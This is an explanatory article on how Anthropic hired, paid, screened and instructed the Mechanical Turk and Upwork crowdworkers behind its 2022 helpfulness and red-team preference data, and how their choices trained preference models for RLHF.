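# How Anthropic recruited, instructed and equipped the crowdworkers behind its 2022 preference data

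## What Anthropic was collecting, and why it used crowdworkers

In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic, the company behind the AI assistant Claude, paid people to chat with its language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. At each turn, these people picked one of two replies, and Anthropic's researchers used the picks to train better models. They were crowdworkers, freelancers who found jobs through online marketplaces. Most came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and the rest from Upwork.

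In the helpfulness task, workers asked the model for help and chose the better reply. In the red-team task, they tried to make it behave badly and chose the worse reply. The main account is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). It describes about 118,000 helpfulness choices and 44,000 red-team choices, mostly between replies from models with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Workers made about four choices per conversation, which implies roughly 40,000 conversations.

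Most of the public detail about the workers comes from section 2 and appendix D of that paper. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the red-team task more fully. Anthropic's researchers wrote both papers, so this is the employer's account of the job. The workers' views appear mostly in the researchers' summaries of surveys and messages.

### From one choice to a trained model

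In an invented example, a worker types that their sourdough starter smells of nail polish remover and asks whether to throw it out. Reply A explains that the smell usually means the starter needs feeding more often. Reply B sympathises and asks how long the worker has been baking. The worker picks A, and the conversation continues from that reply, with two new replies at the next turn.

That is one comparison: the conversation so far, the two replies, and a label recording that the worker chose A. It doesn't record why. The worker may have known that the advice was right, or may just have liked being given advice.

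The researchers fed the comparisons to a preference model. This starts out as an ordinary language model, but further training makes it produce a single number, a score, for any reply in any conversation. The gap between two scores stands for a prediction about people. If A scores $r_A$ and B scores $r_B$, the predicted chance that a worker prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

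If two replies have equal scores, the preference model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the reply the worker chose, so the penalty is large for a confident mistake and almost zero for a confident correct prediction. In red-team comparisons, workers chose the more harmful reply, so the researchers reversed the label to train the model to score the less harmful one higher.

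After training on enough comparisons, the preference model can score replies that no worker has seen, which makes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) possible. In RLHF, the language model writes a reply, the preference model scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The preference model replaces the workers in this loop, and any taste they share, good or bad, can pass through it into the finished assistant.

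Bai and colleagues checked the predicted percentages against real choices. They matched very closely for a preference model trained only on helpfulness data, while one trained on both kinds of data was slightly under-confident. Bai and colleagues caution that the scores predict what people will prefer only if those people resemble the crowdworkers, and that the predictions become unreliable when RLHF pushes scores far above the range in the data.

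Anthropic also relied more on its comparisons than some other developers did. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a similar project from the same period, included a stage of supervised learning, in which a model imitates example replies, but Bai and colleagues skipped it. Apart from a written prompt, described below, human judgment shaped the assistant mainly through the workers' choices.

### Testing a method, and choosing a familiar task

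Bai and colleagues wanted to find out whether this training worked. Would it produce an assistant that people preferred, and would the model lose other abilities along the way? They state that their goal was "not to define or prescribe" the meaning of "helpful" and "harmless", and that for the most part they let the workers interpret the two words as they saw fit. ("For the most part" matters here, because workers did get written instructions, some of them quite detailed.)

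Loose definitions are defensible when the aim is to test a method. The technique works if a preference model can predict the workers' choices and RLHF then produces replies that the workers like better, whatever they meant by "helpful". But Anthropic also put the data online for other researchers to use, and a model trained on it learns an idea of helpfulness that came largely from these crowdworkers.

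Anthropic did not collect a separate dataset for honesty. Bai and colleagues thought other techniques might teach it more efficiently than human feedback alone, and they included it in the helpfulness task, where workers were to choose the "more helpful and honest" reply.

Anthropic chose conversation as the task because Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to have the biggest advantage where people have complex intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize". A program can check a sum, but it would be very hard to write down a rule for whether a message to someone whose dog has just died strikes the right note. Most people shown two such messages could still say which they prefer. The researchers concluded that they should pick tasks as intuitive and familiar as possible, and asking for help in a chat is very familiar.

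Dialogue was also appealing because it is general. Almost any text task can be done in a chat, with source material pasted in if necessary, so one interface could serve for recipes, essays and computer code.

The argument does not extend to every kind of request, however. People can usually tell quickly whether a reply is kind or to the point, but they may need to search for information to find out whether it is true, and intuition can't replace that search. Bai and colleagues did not expect workers to do much fact-checking, so the labels are probably a better guide to how replies struck people than to whether the replies were accurate.

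### The 2021 forerunner

Anthropic had already built a smaller version of this set-up. In December 2021, Askell, Bai and colleagues published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, which set out the aim of building a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant and studied simple ways to do it. One was prompting, which means placing text before a conversation to steer the model.

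The chat interface in that paper already offered two replies at a time, and the researchers used it to compare models and gather feedback. They recruited Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who held the Masters qualification, which the platform gave to some of its workers. Askell and colleagues gave them simple instructions, and the workers had an incentive to finish quickly. The researchers collected about 6,000 comparisons, three to five per conversation.

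The researchers used those comparisons to rank models. When the two replies came from different models, the model behind the chosen reply was counted as the winner, and the researchers converted the wins into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. A model with a lead of 100 Elo points wins about 64% of the time. A few thousand comparisons are enough to rank a handful of models. The 2022 collection, which had to train preference models to recognize what people like, was about 27 times as large.

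The 2021 paper links to the short instructions that workers saw, in a file that jareddk posted on the code-sharing site GitHub as *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. Anthropic told workers to get help with any text-based task and to treat the AI "like a friend or an expert". It said the most important part was choosing the more helpful and honest reply, and workers who were unsure could click a smaller A or B button. It also warned that the AI might make up information and web addresses, and asked workers to check facts "if you can" because "lying isn't helpful". The suggested tasks included fixing a bug in JavaScript and comforting a parent whose daughter had left for college. The instructions don't define "helpful" or mention harm. In 2022, Bai and colleagues kept the line about lying and added the red-team task.

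The same file holds the prompt, a series of sample conversations with an assistant that is polite, honest and "humble-but-knowledgeable". Anthropic's researchers trained a model to behave as if it always had that prompt in its context, a technique they call context distillation. This was the first model that the 2022 workers talked to, so from the start they were choosing between two replies from a model that already followed Anthropic's own outline of a good assistant.

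The Elo gaps between models were narrower in 2022 than in 2021. Bai and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change in how they generated the replies, but they also mention that the mix of workers had changed, and that workers may have come to expect more after chatting mostly with better models. They did not separate these causes. If workers did come to expect more, their standards shifted during the project, and no one could detect that from an individual label.

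### Why a crowd

Bai and colleagues used crowdworkers, though a small, carefully trained panel could also have done this work. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make their dataset about as useful for the effort as a smaller one with much heavier checking. They did not build the smaller dataset to compare the two.

Anthropic's results show why it wanted so many comparisons. The accuracy of its preference models rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data gave about the same improvement. Going from 80,000 comparisons to 160,000 would help about as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. More data kept helping, but each further gain took more comparisons than the last, so they needed to be cheap to collect.

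The researchers also needed the labels in stages, because each stage used models that the previous one had helped to make:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about weekly | 22,000 | none |

In rejection sampling, the model wrote a batch of candidate replies, most often 16, and a preference model from the first stage selected the best of them to show to the worker. The last stage ran for about five weeks, with new models roughly every week, and workers supplied more than 4,000 comparisons a week on them. This would be hard to arrange without workers available at short notice. The table also shows that about 95% of the red-team data concerns replies from the earliest kind of model, before any of the workers' labels had influenced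 the replies they saw.

### How the two marketplaces paid

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005 and closed it on September 30, 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). The site offered small jobs such as labelling data, transcribing audio and answering surveys, often for a few cents each, as The Next Web describes in *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). In its documentation, Amazon reported a workforce of more than 500,000 people in 190 countries.

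Customers, called "requesters", posted tasks on the site for workers to pick up. AWS's *Introduction to Amazon Mechanical Turk* defines the reward as money that the requester pays for satisfactory work. The requester set the amount, and Amazon's *Pricing* page lists a fee of 20% on top, with a further 20% for tasks with ten or more assignments. Workers were paid per completed task, so a worker who took twice as long earned half as much per hour.

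Anthropic paid its workers on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, by the hour, which suits a job made up of conversations with no natural end. Upwork's *Hourly vs. Fixed-Rate Projects* recommends hourly contracts for open-ended jobs and fixed prices for jobs with a clear scope. Freelancers on hourly contracts log their time in a work diary, while clients on fixed-price contracts put the money in escrow before each stage of the work begins.

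Ganguli and colleagues report paying red-team workers on Mechanical Turk between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, and those on Upwork $20 an hour. They found that workers could finish at least two sets an hour, which comes to $15 to $19, at or above California's minimum wage of $15 at the time. A Mechanical Turk worker who finished three sets in an hour would have made $22.50 to $28.50, but working faster would not have raised an Upwork worker's hourly pay.

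Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where people could take their time, but Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster. The Mechanical Turk workers, who earned more per hour the faster they finished a conversation, supplied about 80% of the comparisons.

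## Hiring workers on Mechanical Turk and Upwork, and choosing whom to keep

Anthropic's researchers let people start work without first testing how well they could choose between replies. They then read what the busiest workers had written and kept those whose conversations impressed them.

### How the researchers made their short list

Anthropic first invited Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who held the Masters qualification, as it had in 2021. Workers could not apply for this status. Amazon used a private formula to give it to people who had completed many tasks and received consistently good ratings (Trenge and Griffith, 2024, *Master Turkers*). Requesters who wanted only Masters paid Amazon an extra 5%.

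Bai and colleagues evaluated only the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who accounted for about 80% of the data. (Mechanical Turk's share of the whole dataset is also about 80%, but that is a separate figure.) They looked mainly at how sophisticated and varied each person's conversations were, because they could judge this easily by reading. They did not check how often a worker's choices matched anyone else's.

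A hypothetical worker who asked for the capital of one country after another would do badly in such a review, while one who asked for help with a wedding speech, objected to the draft's tone and then wanted it cut by half would do well. Either worker could be good or bad at choosing between two replies.

The workers who passed went on a "select" list, and Anthropic kept working with them throughout the research. The researchers banned a few others who provided very low-quality data. They invited the select workers to a Slack channel and also emailed them, so that workers could report problems and the researchers could check that the pay was fair. They later used Slack to send guidance on the task as well. The researchers hired more people on Upwork and vetted them in what they call a "similar, lightweight way".

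The researchers also tried Mechanical Turk's general and international workforce, and thought the data was considerably worse. They based this on spot-checks and say they did no systematic study, so it isn't entirely clear what was worse. Someone writing in a second language might write clumsy messages but still choose sensibly between replies, and a spot-check of the writing wouldn't show that.

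Still, low quality in the open pool would not be surprising. In surveys by OConnel et al. (2025), only 9.89% of 354 Mechanical Turk participants gave high-quality data, compared with 43.34% of 345 on Prolific, a rival platform. These results only loosely support Anthropic's decision to stay with American Masters, because they came from surveys rather than chats and were published three years after Anthropic's.

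Anthropic's researchers mostly left workers to decide what "helpful" meant, but the short list gave them more influence over the labels than this hands-off approach suggests. They chose the workers who would make most of those decisions, and they picked people whose conversations they liked.

### The select workers and the wider pool

The select group had around 30 members, about 15 from each marketplace. The Mechanical Turk figure is consistent with a review of roughly 20 people, although Bai and colleagues don't say how many passed. The select workers regularly received high-priority tasks.

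A second, larger group also came from American Masters on Mechanical Turk. Its members mainly received red-team tasks, on a less regular schedule. The helpfulness and red-team labels therefore came from somewhat different people, which matters when combining the labels to train one model.

Ganguli and colleagues' red-team work involved 324 people, 307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. About 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the 38,961 conversations. Those 50 averaged about 620 conversations each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30.

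The red-team data was less concentrated than the early data, 80% of which came from 20 people, but it still depended on a small minority of workers. Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers were much better than others at getting harmful replies. They used a statistical model to allow for differences between workers and between the two marketplaces, and their main results about which models were hardest to attack still held, but this analysis did not test whether the busiest workers chose well.

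### Pay and pace

Ganguli and colleagues' rates for Mechanical Turk come to $1.50 to $1.90 per red-team conversation. Each conversation had about four comparisons, so Anthropic paid roughly 40 to 50 cents per comparison, before Amazon's fees. Ganguli and colleagues put the total cost of the red-team workers at $60,000 or more, or at least $1.54 per conversation, which is consistent with those rates.

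Bai and colleagues don't give dollar rates for the helpfulness task, but they say they tried to pay everyone significantly above California's minimum wage. A red-team worker who completed two sets of conversations an hour at the lowest rate earned only that minimum, and had to work faster or get a higher rate to earn significantly more.

Workers who are paid per task lose money when they are delayed. After Anthropic introduced rejection sampling, which generates batches of candidate replies, workers told the researchers that these conversations were slower, and the researchers raised the pay. They also frequently gave bonuses to Mechanical Turk workers who ran into technical problems. Upwork workers didn't need this protection because they were paid for the time they spent waiting.

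The bonuses that Bai and colleagues describe made up for lost time. They don't mention any for careful choices. A Mechanical Turk worker who spent an extra minute comparing two long replies therefore earned less per hour than one who skimmed them. (Some red-team workers also saved time by recycling the same attack, as a later section describes.)

Experts in online safety work advised Ganguli and colleagues to pay for time rather than set quotas, because quotas add to the stress of handling upsetting material. The researchers followed this advice for a later task, paying Upwork workers at least $20 an hour to read and rate red-team conversations. They did not change the main red-team task on Mechanical Turk to hourly pay.

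Among the select workers, those from Mechanical Turk usually supplied 80–85% of each week's comparisons and those from Upwork the other 15–20%. The two groups were similar in size, so the average Mechanical Turk worker supplied roughly four to six times as many comparisons as the average Upwork worker.

In the last stage of the collection, workers made about 4,400 comparisons a week. If the select workers made all of them, the average worker from Mechanical Turk made about 235 to 250 a week, in around 60 conversations, and the average worker from Upwork made about 45 to 60, in 11 to 15 conversations.

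Bai and colleagues say the gap arose because Mechanical Turk workers tended to opt in to more work and because their pay encouraged quicker conversations. They don't separate the two effects. The distinction matters because workers who hurry are probably less careful, while those who only take on more work may not be. Either way, the workers with a reason to hurry had the most influence on the preference models, because each comparison counted equally in training.

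### Whether the Masters qualification picks out better workers

Anthropic first filtered workers by Amazon's Masters qualification, with which other researchers have had mixed results. Most of the discouraging evidence comes from surveys. Rouse (2019), in *Reliability of MTurk Data from Masters and Workers*, gave one group of workers a personality test and another a test of cognitive ability. In both cases, samples restricted to Masters gave no more reliable data than unrestricted samples.

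Trenge and Griffith found that Masters answered less consistently than non-Masters. They gave 309 workers two short questionnaires and calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a group answers related questions. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. On a self-esteem questionnaire, non-Masters reached 0.76 and Masters only 0.34. Half of the self-esteem questions have reversed wording, so anyone who ticks "agree" for every question contradicts themselves. On a questionnaire about positive feelings, the gap was smaller, at 0.82 for non-Masters and 0.73 for Masters.

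Workers in this study reported their own status, which is a serious weakness. About half said they were Masters, a status Amazon gave for a long record of good work, yet nearly half of those had been on the site for less than a year. Some of them may not have been Masters. The survey also paid only 12 cents, which gave workers little reason to read closely.

The participants in *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) had stronger credentials, since all were Masters with at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 98% or more. They read about an imaginary product and answered questions on it, and 22.34% failed attention checks. Filtering on reputation evidently doesn't remove many of the inattentive workers, at least in a dull survey.

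Chatting with a model is a different kind of job, and the most relevant evidence on it favours Masters. For *Prompted LLMs as Chatbot Modules for Long Open-domain Conversation* (2023), researchers had Mechanical Turk workers talk to chatbots and score them, and found that Masters wrote more fluent messages and gave fewer random or generic responses. Non-Masters often gave average scores of 99% to chatbots that were plainly repeating and contradicting themselves. The researchers don't quantify the overall difference, but Anthropic would have cared about this kind of difference.

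Masters have had mixed results on labelling tasks. *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing* (Morinaga, Saito and colleagues, 2020) compared them with workers who had first passed a test. The Masters did well on an easy task but were less accurate than the other group on a difficult one. For *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022), researchers tried hiring Masters to mark the important words in a text, and some still consistently did poor work.

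The qualification probably kept out some of the worst workers but gave Anthropic little assurance about the rest. The researchers chose whom to keep mainly by reading the conversations.

### Whether people who write well judge well

Bai and colleagues conjectured that workers who wrote well and had more interesting discussions with the AI would tend to be better judges of which replies were helpful or harmless. So they checked workers' writing, which was simpler and more intuitive than checking their labels. They did not test the conjecture directly.

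One of Anthropic's failed experiments is relevant to the conjecture that good writers are good judges. Workers reviewed each other's conversations, and the researchers considered using workers' performance as reviewers as a proxy for their quality as writers, but it agreed poorly with the researchers' own spot-checks. If good writers were reliably good judges, the two measures should have agreed better. The reviewing scores were noisy, though, so this is only weak evidence against the conjecture.

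Teachers who have students mark each other's work similarly worry that weak writers can't tell what is wrong with someone else's essay. Wu and Schunn, in *Assessor writing performance on peer feedback*, studied 234 American high-school students who reviewed classmates' essays anonymously. Neither the students' overall writing performance nor their performance on the specific skill in question was related to how accurately they identified problems. A student who struggled with a particular part of an essay could spot the same fault in a classmate's essay as accurately as anyone else, though better writers gave more helpful feedback.

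Choosing between two replies is more like spotting a problem than explaining how to fix it, so this result goes against Anthropic's conjecture. But Wu and Schunn think the support built into the reviewing process helped weaker writers keep up. Anthropic's workers had much looser guidance, and a person's skill may matter more without a detailed marking scheme.

Piech, Do and colleagues (2013), in *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs*, found slightly more encouraging results. They analysed 63,199 grades that students gave each other in two runs of an online course on designing websites and other interfaces. Students who scored well on their own assignments tended to be "somewhat more reliable as graders", meaning their grades were closer to the consensus of many students.

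The effect was small, though. Piech and colleagues built a statistical model that corrected for harsh, generous and erratic graders. Letting the model also give more weight to graders who had done well themselves reduced its typical error from 5.40 points to 5.30 in the first run and from 4.81 to 4.73 in the second. A student's reliability on one assignment was also only weakly related to their reliability on the next. The researchers had only four or five grades per student, so this could be noise. If it isn't, being a good judge is not a very stable trait, which is a problem for any method that picks good judges once and then relies on them for months.

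In both studies, students graded other students' work, and it was fairly clear what good work looked like. Anthropic's workers were also expressing taste, and there is evidence that expertise changes taste. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts and ordinary readers compared human and AI imitations of well-known authors. In one set of comparisons, the experts preferred the human version 82.7% of the time and the ordinary readers 44.0% of the time. The ordinary readers often praised a passage for flowing well or being easy to follow, and one complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist famous for long sentences. The experts wrote longer explanations and more often pointed to particular lines.

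So a panel of skilled writers might well have labelled Anthropic's data differently, but it's much less clear that their labels would have been better. Literary experts know more about prose, but someone who wants help with a tax form is probably better off with a reply that is easy to follow.

The evidence for the conjecture that good writers are also good judges is thin overall, and I would not use it to argue that the labels are good. There are better reasons for choosing workers by their writing, and they don't depend on the conjecture. The workers' messages are part of the data, and a preference model can't learn what makes a good reply to an unusual request if nobody makes unusual requests. Interesting conversations also take effort, so reading them probably helps to weed out people who click at random.

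Anthropic could have tested judgment directly. In *Needle in a Haystack* (2022), researchers screened 200 Mechanical Turk workers in two rounds to find people to evaluate summaries, and kept 12. On a longer task, those 12 agreed with each other more than expert annotators did. At that rate, Anthropic would have had to screen about 500 people to find 30. It would also have selected people who think alike, even though it hoped to benefit from varied data and the wisdom of a crowd.

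### When a few people supply most of the data

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied how it can affect a dataset when a few people do most of the work, as when 20 people do 80% of it. They trained the language model BERT on each of three collections of questions and sentences written by crowdworkers. When they added the writer's identity to each example, the model's accuracy rose by between 1.6 and 4.2 percentage points, although in one of the three collections the gain could easily have been due to chance.

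The model could also often work out the author from the text. In a collection of science questions called OpenBookQA, one person had written 24% of the examples, and the model recognised that person's work with an F1 score of 0.8. (F1 combines how many of the person's examples the model found with how often it was right when it named them, and 1 is perfect.)

Geva and colleagues then tested the model on examples written by people whose work was not in its training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on an ordinary random test. On the other two collections, it fell in roughly half of the cases. To check whether the new people had written harder questions, the researchers moved a small share of the most prolific writers' examples into the training data. In two of the collections, accuracy on those writers' remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points, so the earlier errors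 came from the model's lack of training on their habits rather than from the difficulty of their questions.

The third collection, MNLI, barely changed. It had about 400,000 examples from 380 people, who shared the work more evenly. Geva and colleagues suggest that this made it more robust. Anthropic's dataset was also large, with about 162,000 comparisons, but a few people contributed most of it.

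Geva and colleagues studied text that workers wrote, whereas Anthropic's workers judged replies written by models. But Anthropic's workers wrote the other half of each conversation, and the preference model takes the whole conversation as input. If one prolific worker wrote requests in a certain style and preferred long answers, for example, the model could learn to associate that style with a preference for long answers.

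An ordinary test would not reveal whether the preference model had learned patterns specific to particular workers. Bai and colleagues held back 5% of their main dataset for testing, and if the same prolific workers appear in both parts, those patterns may account for some of the model's measured accuracy. Geva and colleagues recommend testing on examples from workers who contributed nothing to the training data. The public red-team data includes an anonymous number for each worker, so other researchers can run that test on it.

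### Who the select workers were

Bai and colleagues surveyed both groups of workers, and 28 select workers and 115 people from the wider pool answered. Of the select workers who answered, 15 were men and 13 were women. Twenty-three were between 25 and 44, and none were over 54. Nineteen described themselves as white, and 20 had a college or graduate degree. Only 11% were 45 or older, compared with 39% of those from the wider pool. The share of graduates in both groups was far higher than in the US population, where Ganguli and colleagues put it at about a third.

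The survey counts each worker once, so it is a better guide to who the workers were than to who made most of the choices. The half of the group from Mechanical Turk made at least four-fifths of the group's choices, but the published figures don't separate the two halves. The survey answers were anonymous, so nobody can check whether, for example, older and younger workers preferred different replies.

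The mix of workers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues say that worker quality probably improved. They note that this complicates one of their main results, the success of retraining the models roughly every week on new comparisons, because better workers may account for some of the models' improvement.

The researchers generally discouraged repetition, and they suspect that workers who had done the task many times drifted towards more esoteric conversations. If so, the later data would be less like ordinary use of an assistant, even if the workers' choices were better.

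## The chat interface and the preference scale

Workers did the whole job in a chat window. A box of basic instructions popped up when they first opened the window, and they could consult the instructions again at any point. They then alternated between writing messages and choosing replies until they ended the conversation.

### One conversation, four comparisons

Suppose a worker asks the model how to fix peeling paint on their bathroom ceiling. The model gives two replies. Reply A recommends scraping off the loose paint, sanding the edges, priming and repainting, while reply B recommends painting over the flakes. The worker strongly prefers A, so they press a button near the A end of a row that runs from A to B. The conversation continues with only reply A, and the worker types the next message.

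They ask which primer to buy, then mention that the house dates from the 1950s and ask about lead, and finally request a shopping list. This invented chat produces four comparisons:

| Turn | Messages before the choice | Chosen reply | Rejected reply | Strength | Kept for training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Scrape, sand, prime and repaint | Paint over the flakes | Strong | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | Names a primer and explains why | Names a primer | Mild | Yes |
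| 3 | 5 | Test for lead before sanding | Don't worry about lead | Strong | Yes |
| 4 | 7 | A shopping list | A very similar shopping list | Weakest | No |

Each comparison includes the conversation so far, with only the replies that the worker chose. By the fourth turn, the worker has read eight replies, and the three they chose earlier are part of the conversation.

A label also reflects what the worker knew at the time. On turn 3 this worker learns that sanding could spread lead dust, but their label from the first comparison still marks a reply that recommended sanding as the better one.

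The two replies could come from one model or from two. A single model can answer the same message differently because it picks its words partly at random. At the start of the project, the context-distilled model usually wrote both replies. In the last phase, Bai and colleagues often ran several RLHF models at once, so they could see which models workers preferred while collecting training data. They thought the mixture might also make the data more varied.

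In the 2021 tests comparing two models in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Anthropic's researchers randomised which model appeared as A, in case people favoured one position. They also made both replies appear at the speed of the slower model, so that workers couldn't easily tell the models apart by their pace.

People comparing two responses may favor one because of its position. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia in which people preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The researchers couldn't tell whether position caused the difference, because stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

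### How each choice steers the conversation

A helpfulness conversation tends to improve as it continues because workers keep the better reply at each turn. A language model continues the text in front of it, so one careful reply makes another more likely. Bai and colleagues describe this data as going "up" in desirability. Red-team conversations went "down" because workers kept the more harmful reply.

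The worker with the peeling ceiling therefore never finds out whether the model, after advising them to paint over the flakes, would have admitted its mistake or blamed the brand of paint when the new paint peeled too. Three choices between two replies allow eight possible conversations before the fourth turn, and the worker sees only one of them.

The finished assistant usually has no second reply to replace a bad one, so bad advice stays in the chat and the assistant has to put things right from there. The helpfulness data probably contains fewer of these situations than ordinary use does, which would give the preference model less training in scoring attempts to recover from a mistake.

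It would still contain some, because sometimes both replies are poor and the worker has to continue from one of them anyway. Workers also sometimes pick a reply without noticing what is wrong with it, as happened with the sanding.

The preference models predicted workers' choices somewhat better on the first turn than on later ones, but Bai and colleagues found that accuracy was nearly constant after the first turn. If steering had made each new pair of replies harder to tell apart than the last, accuracy should have kept falling.

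Steering also complicates tests that compare models. The researchers who ran the 2021 tests noted that weaker models may do worse early in a conversation, which affects what can happen later and could bias the results. For example, if a worker keeps the strong model's replies for the first two turns, the weak model's third reply builds on a better conversation than it would have produced alone, so the test might understate the difference between the models.

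### Letting Upwork workers edit a reply

Workers who can only choose between two replies can't show the model anything better than the better of the two. During the last phase, Anthropic let its Upwork workers get around this limit by editing one of the replies. For instance, if both replies about primer included an invented web address, a worker could delete it from one of them.

When a worker edited a reply, the researchers discarded the original pair of replies and recorded the edited reply as better than its unedited version. Nobody chose between these two versions, so the researchers were assuming that the edit was an improvement, which is reasonable when a worker has taken the trouble to make it.

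An edited pair can be very informative, because the two texts may differ only in the part that the worker disliked. In an ordinary pair, the replies may differ in length, tone, accuracy and layout at once, and the label doesn't show which difference mattered.

Bai and colleagues don't explain why only Upwork workers had the option, but hourly pay is a likely reason. Mechanical Turk workers were paid by the task, so they would have earned less if they stopped to rewrite paragraphs.

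Editing had little influence on the dataset. Bai and colleagues estimate that it affected less than 10% of the data from the last phase, which produced 22,000 comparisons. That makes fewer than 2,200 edited comparisons, or under 2% of all the helpfulness comparisons.

### The buttons between A and B

The row of buttons let workers show how strongly they preferred one reply over the other. Bai and colleagues show the row in a screenshot but don't give the number of buttons in their text. The instructions refer to the buttons towards the middle as "the small A or small B".

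Workers had no button for a tie. Anthropic told them to choose towards the middle of the scale if the replies were equally helpful or equally unhelpful, especially if both had serious problems. It said this would help avoid teaching the AI bad behaviour. The researchers then left out every comparison that a worker marked with the weakest available preference.

The rule and the filter together let workers discard a comparison without ending the conversation. If both replies contain a made-up flight price, firmly choosing either one would reward a fabrication. The worker can instead press a small button, which keeps the pair out of the training data, and continue chatting.

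A weak preference can mean several things. A worker might press the small A because both replies are excellent, because both are terrible, or because they can't tell which is better. The researchers lose this distinction when they drop the comparison, although someone trying to improve a model would want to know when both replies were terrible. Nvidia's annotators had a separate option for two bad replies, "Neither response is valid".

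The filter also changes what the preference model's percentages mean. Suppose 100 workers compare the same two replies. Thirty can't choose between them and press a middle button, 56 choose A, and 14 choose B. Filtering out those 30 comparisons leaves A with 80% of the wins. If they had been kept and split evenly, A would have won 71%. A model trained on the filtered data predicts the choices of workers who had a clear enough preference, so it overstates how strongly workers in general favor one reply over the other.

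### What training does with a label

Bai and colleagues gave equal weight to every comparison that passed the filter. They treated each one as a choice between two replies and made no further use of how strongly the crowdworker preferred one of them.

The preference model predicts that a worker will choose the higher-scoring of two replies with probability $P = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0.5 gives a probability of 62%. Bai and colleagues also convert these gaps to Elo ratings. One point of preference score equals about 174 Elo points, so a gap of 0.5 is about 87 Elo points and a gap of 2 about 348.

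The penalty that training tries to reduce, $-\log P$ for the choice the worker actually made, is called the loss. The 2021 paper writes it in terms of the two scores:

$$L = \log\left(1+e^{r_{\text{bad}}-r_{\text{good}}}\right)$$

Here $r_{\text{good}}$ is the score of the reply that the label marks as better, and $r_{\text{bad}}$ is the score of the other.

| Lead of the chosen reply | Predicted chance of that choice | Loss | Push to widen the lead |
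|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The last column shows how quickly the loss falls as the lead grows, which determines how hard the comparison pushes the two scores apart. This push depends only on the current scores. In the ceiling conversation, the worker mildly preferred a primer recommendation with an explanation, and strongly preferred a warning about lead to false reassurance. If the preference model currently scores the better reply 0.5 higher in both cases, both comparisons push with the same force of 0.38.

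The preference model can still learn something about how strong preferences are, because people tend to agree more often when one reply is much better. If 95 out of 100 workers choose A, the best-fitting score gap is about 2.9, compared with about 0.4 for a 60–40 split.

The share of workers who prefer a reply doesn't show how strongly they prefer it. For example, 95% of workers might slightly prefer a reply with a friendly closing line. In another pair, one reply might contain a dangerous error that 75% of workers notice, so they strongly prefer the other reply, while the remaining 25% miss the error and choose the reply that contains it. The friendly closing line produces a score gap of 2.9, and the absence of a dangerous error produces a gap of only 1.1. RLHF then rewards adding closing lines more than removing errors, which no worker would have wanted.

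Strength labels would help with this only if workers used the buttons in similar ways. One worker may choose the far end of the scale every time while another saves it for very bad responses, and weighting by strength would give the first worker more influence without justification. Equal weighting avoids that problem. It also suits a collection in which only one worker judges each pair, since there is no second rating to check the strength of the preference against.

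### How other developers used preference strength

Meta kept the strength labels when it trained its Llama 2 chat model in 2023. Its annotators also chose between two replies, and then marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). Meta's researchers used the answer to set a margin $m$, which they subtracted from the score gap in the loss:

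$$L = \log\left(1+e^{-(d-m)}\right)$$

In one version, the margins were 3, 2, 1 and 0, from the strongest preference to the weakest. If the chosen reply already scores 2 points higher than the other, the loss without a margin is 0.13, and training changes the scores little. If the annotator rated that reply significantly better, the margin of 3 raises the loss to 1.31, and training keeps pushing the scores apart.

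These margins raised average accuracy on Meta's helpfulness test only slightly, from 62.5% to 62.9%. Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.7% on pairs where one reply was significantly better, and was almost unchanged on the closest pairs (54.5% without margins, 54.3% with them).

Accuracy on the closest pairs was barely better than chance, which supports Anthropic's decision to drop its weakest preferences, since a model seems to have little to learn from such labels. Meta also found that the share of near-ties grew sharply as its models improved, so Anthropic's filter probably removed more comparisons towards the end of the project than at the start.

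Margins also have drawbacks. They pushed Meta's scores towards extremes, and the simple formula above no longer converts a gap into a percentage if the gap includes a margin. Bai and colleagues relied on that conversion to interpret the scores.

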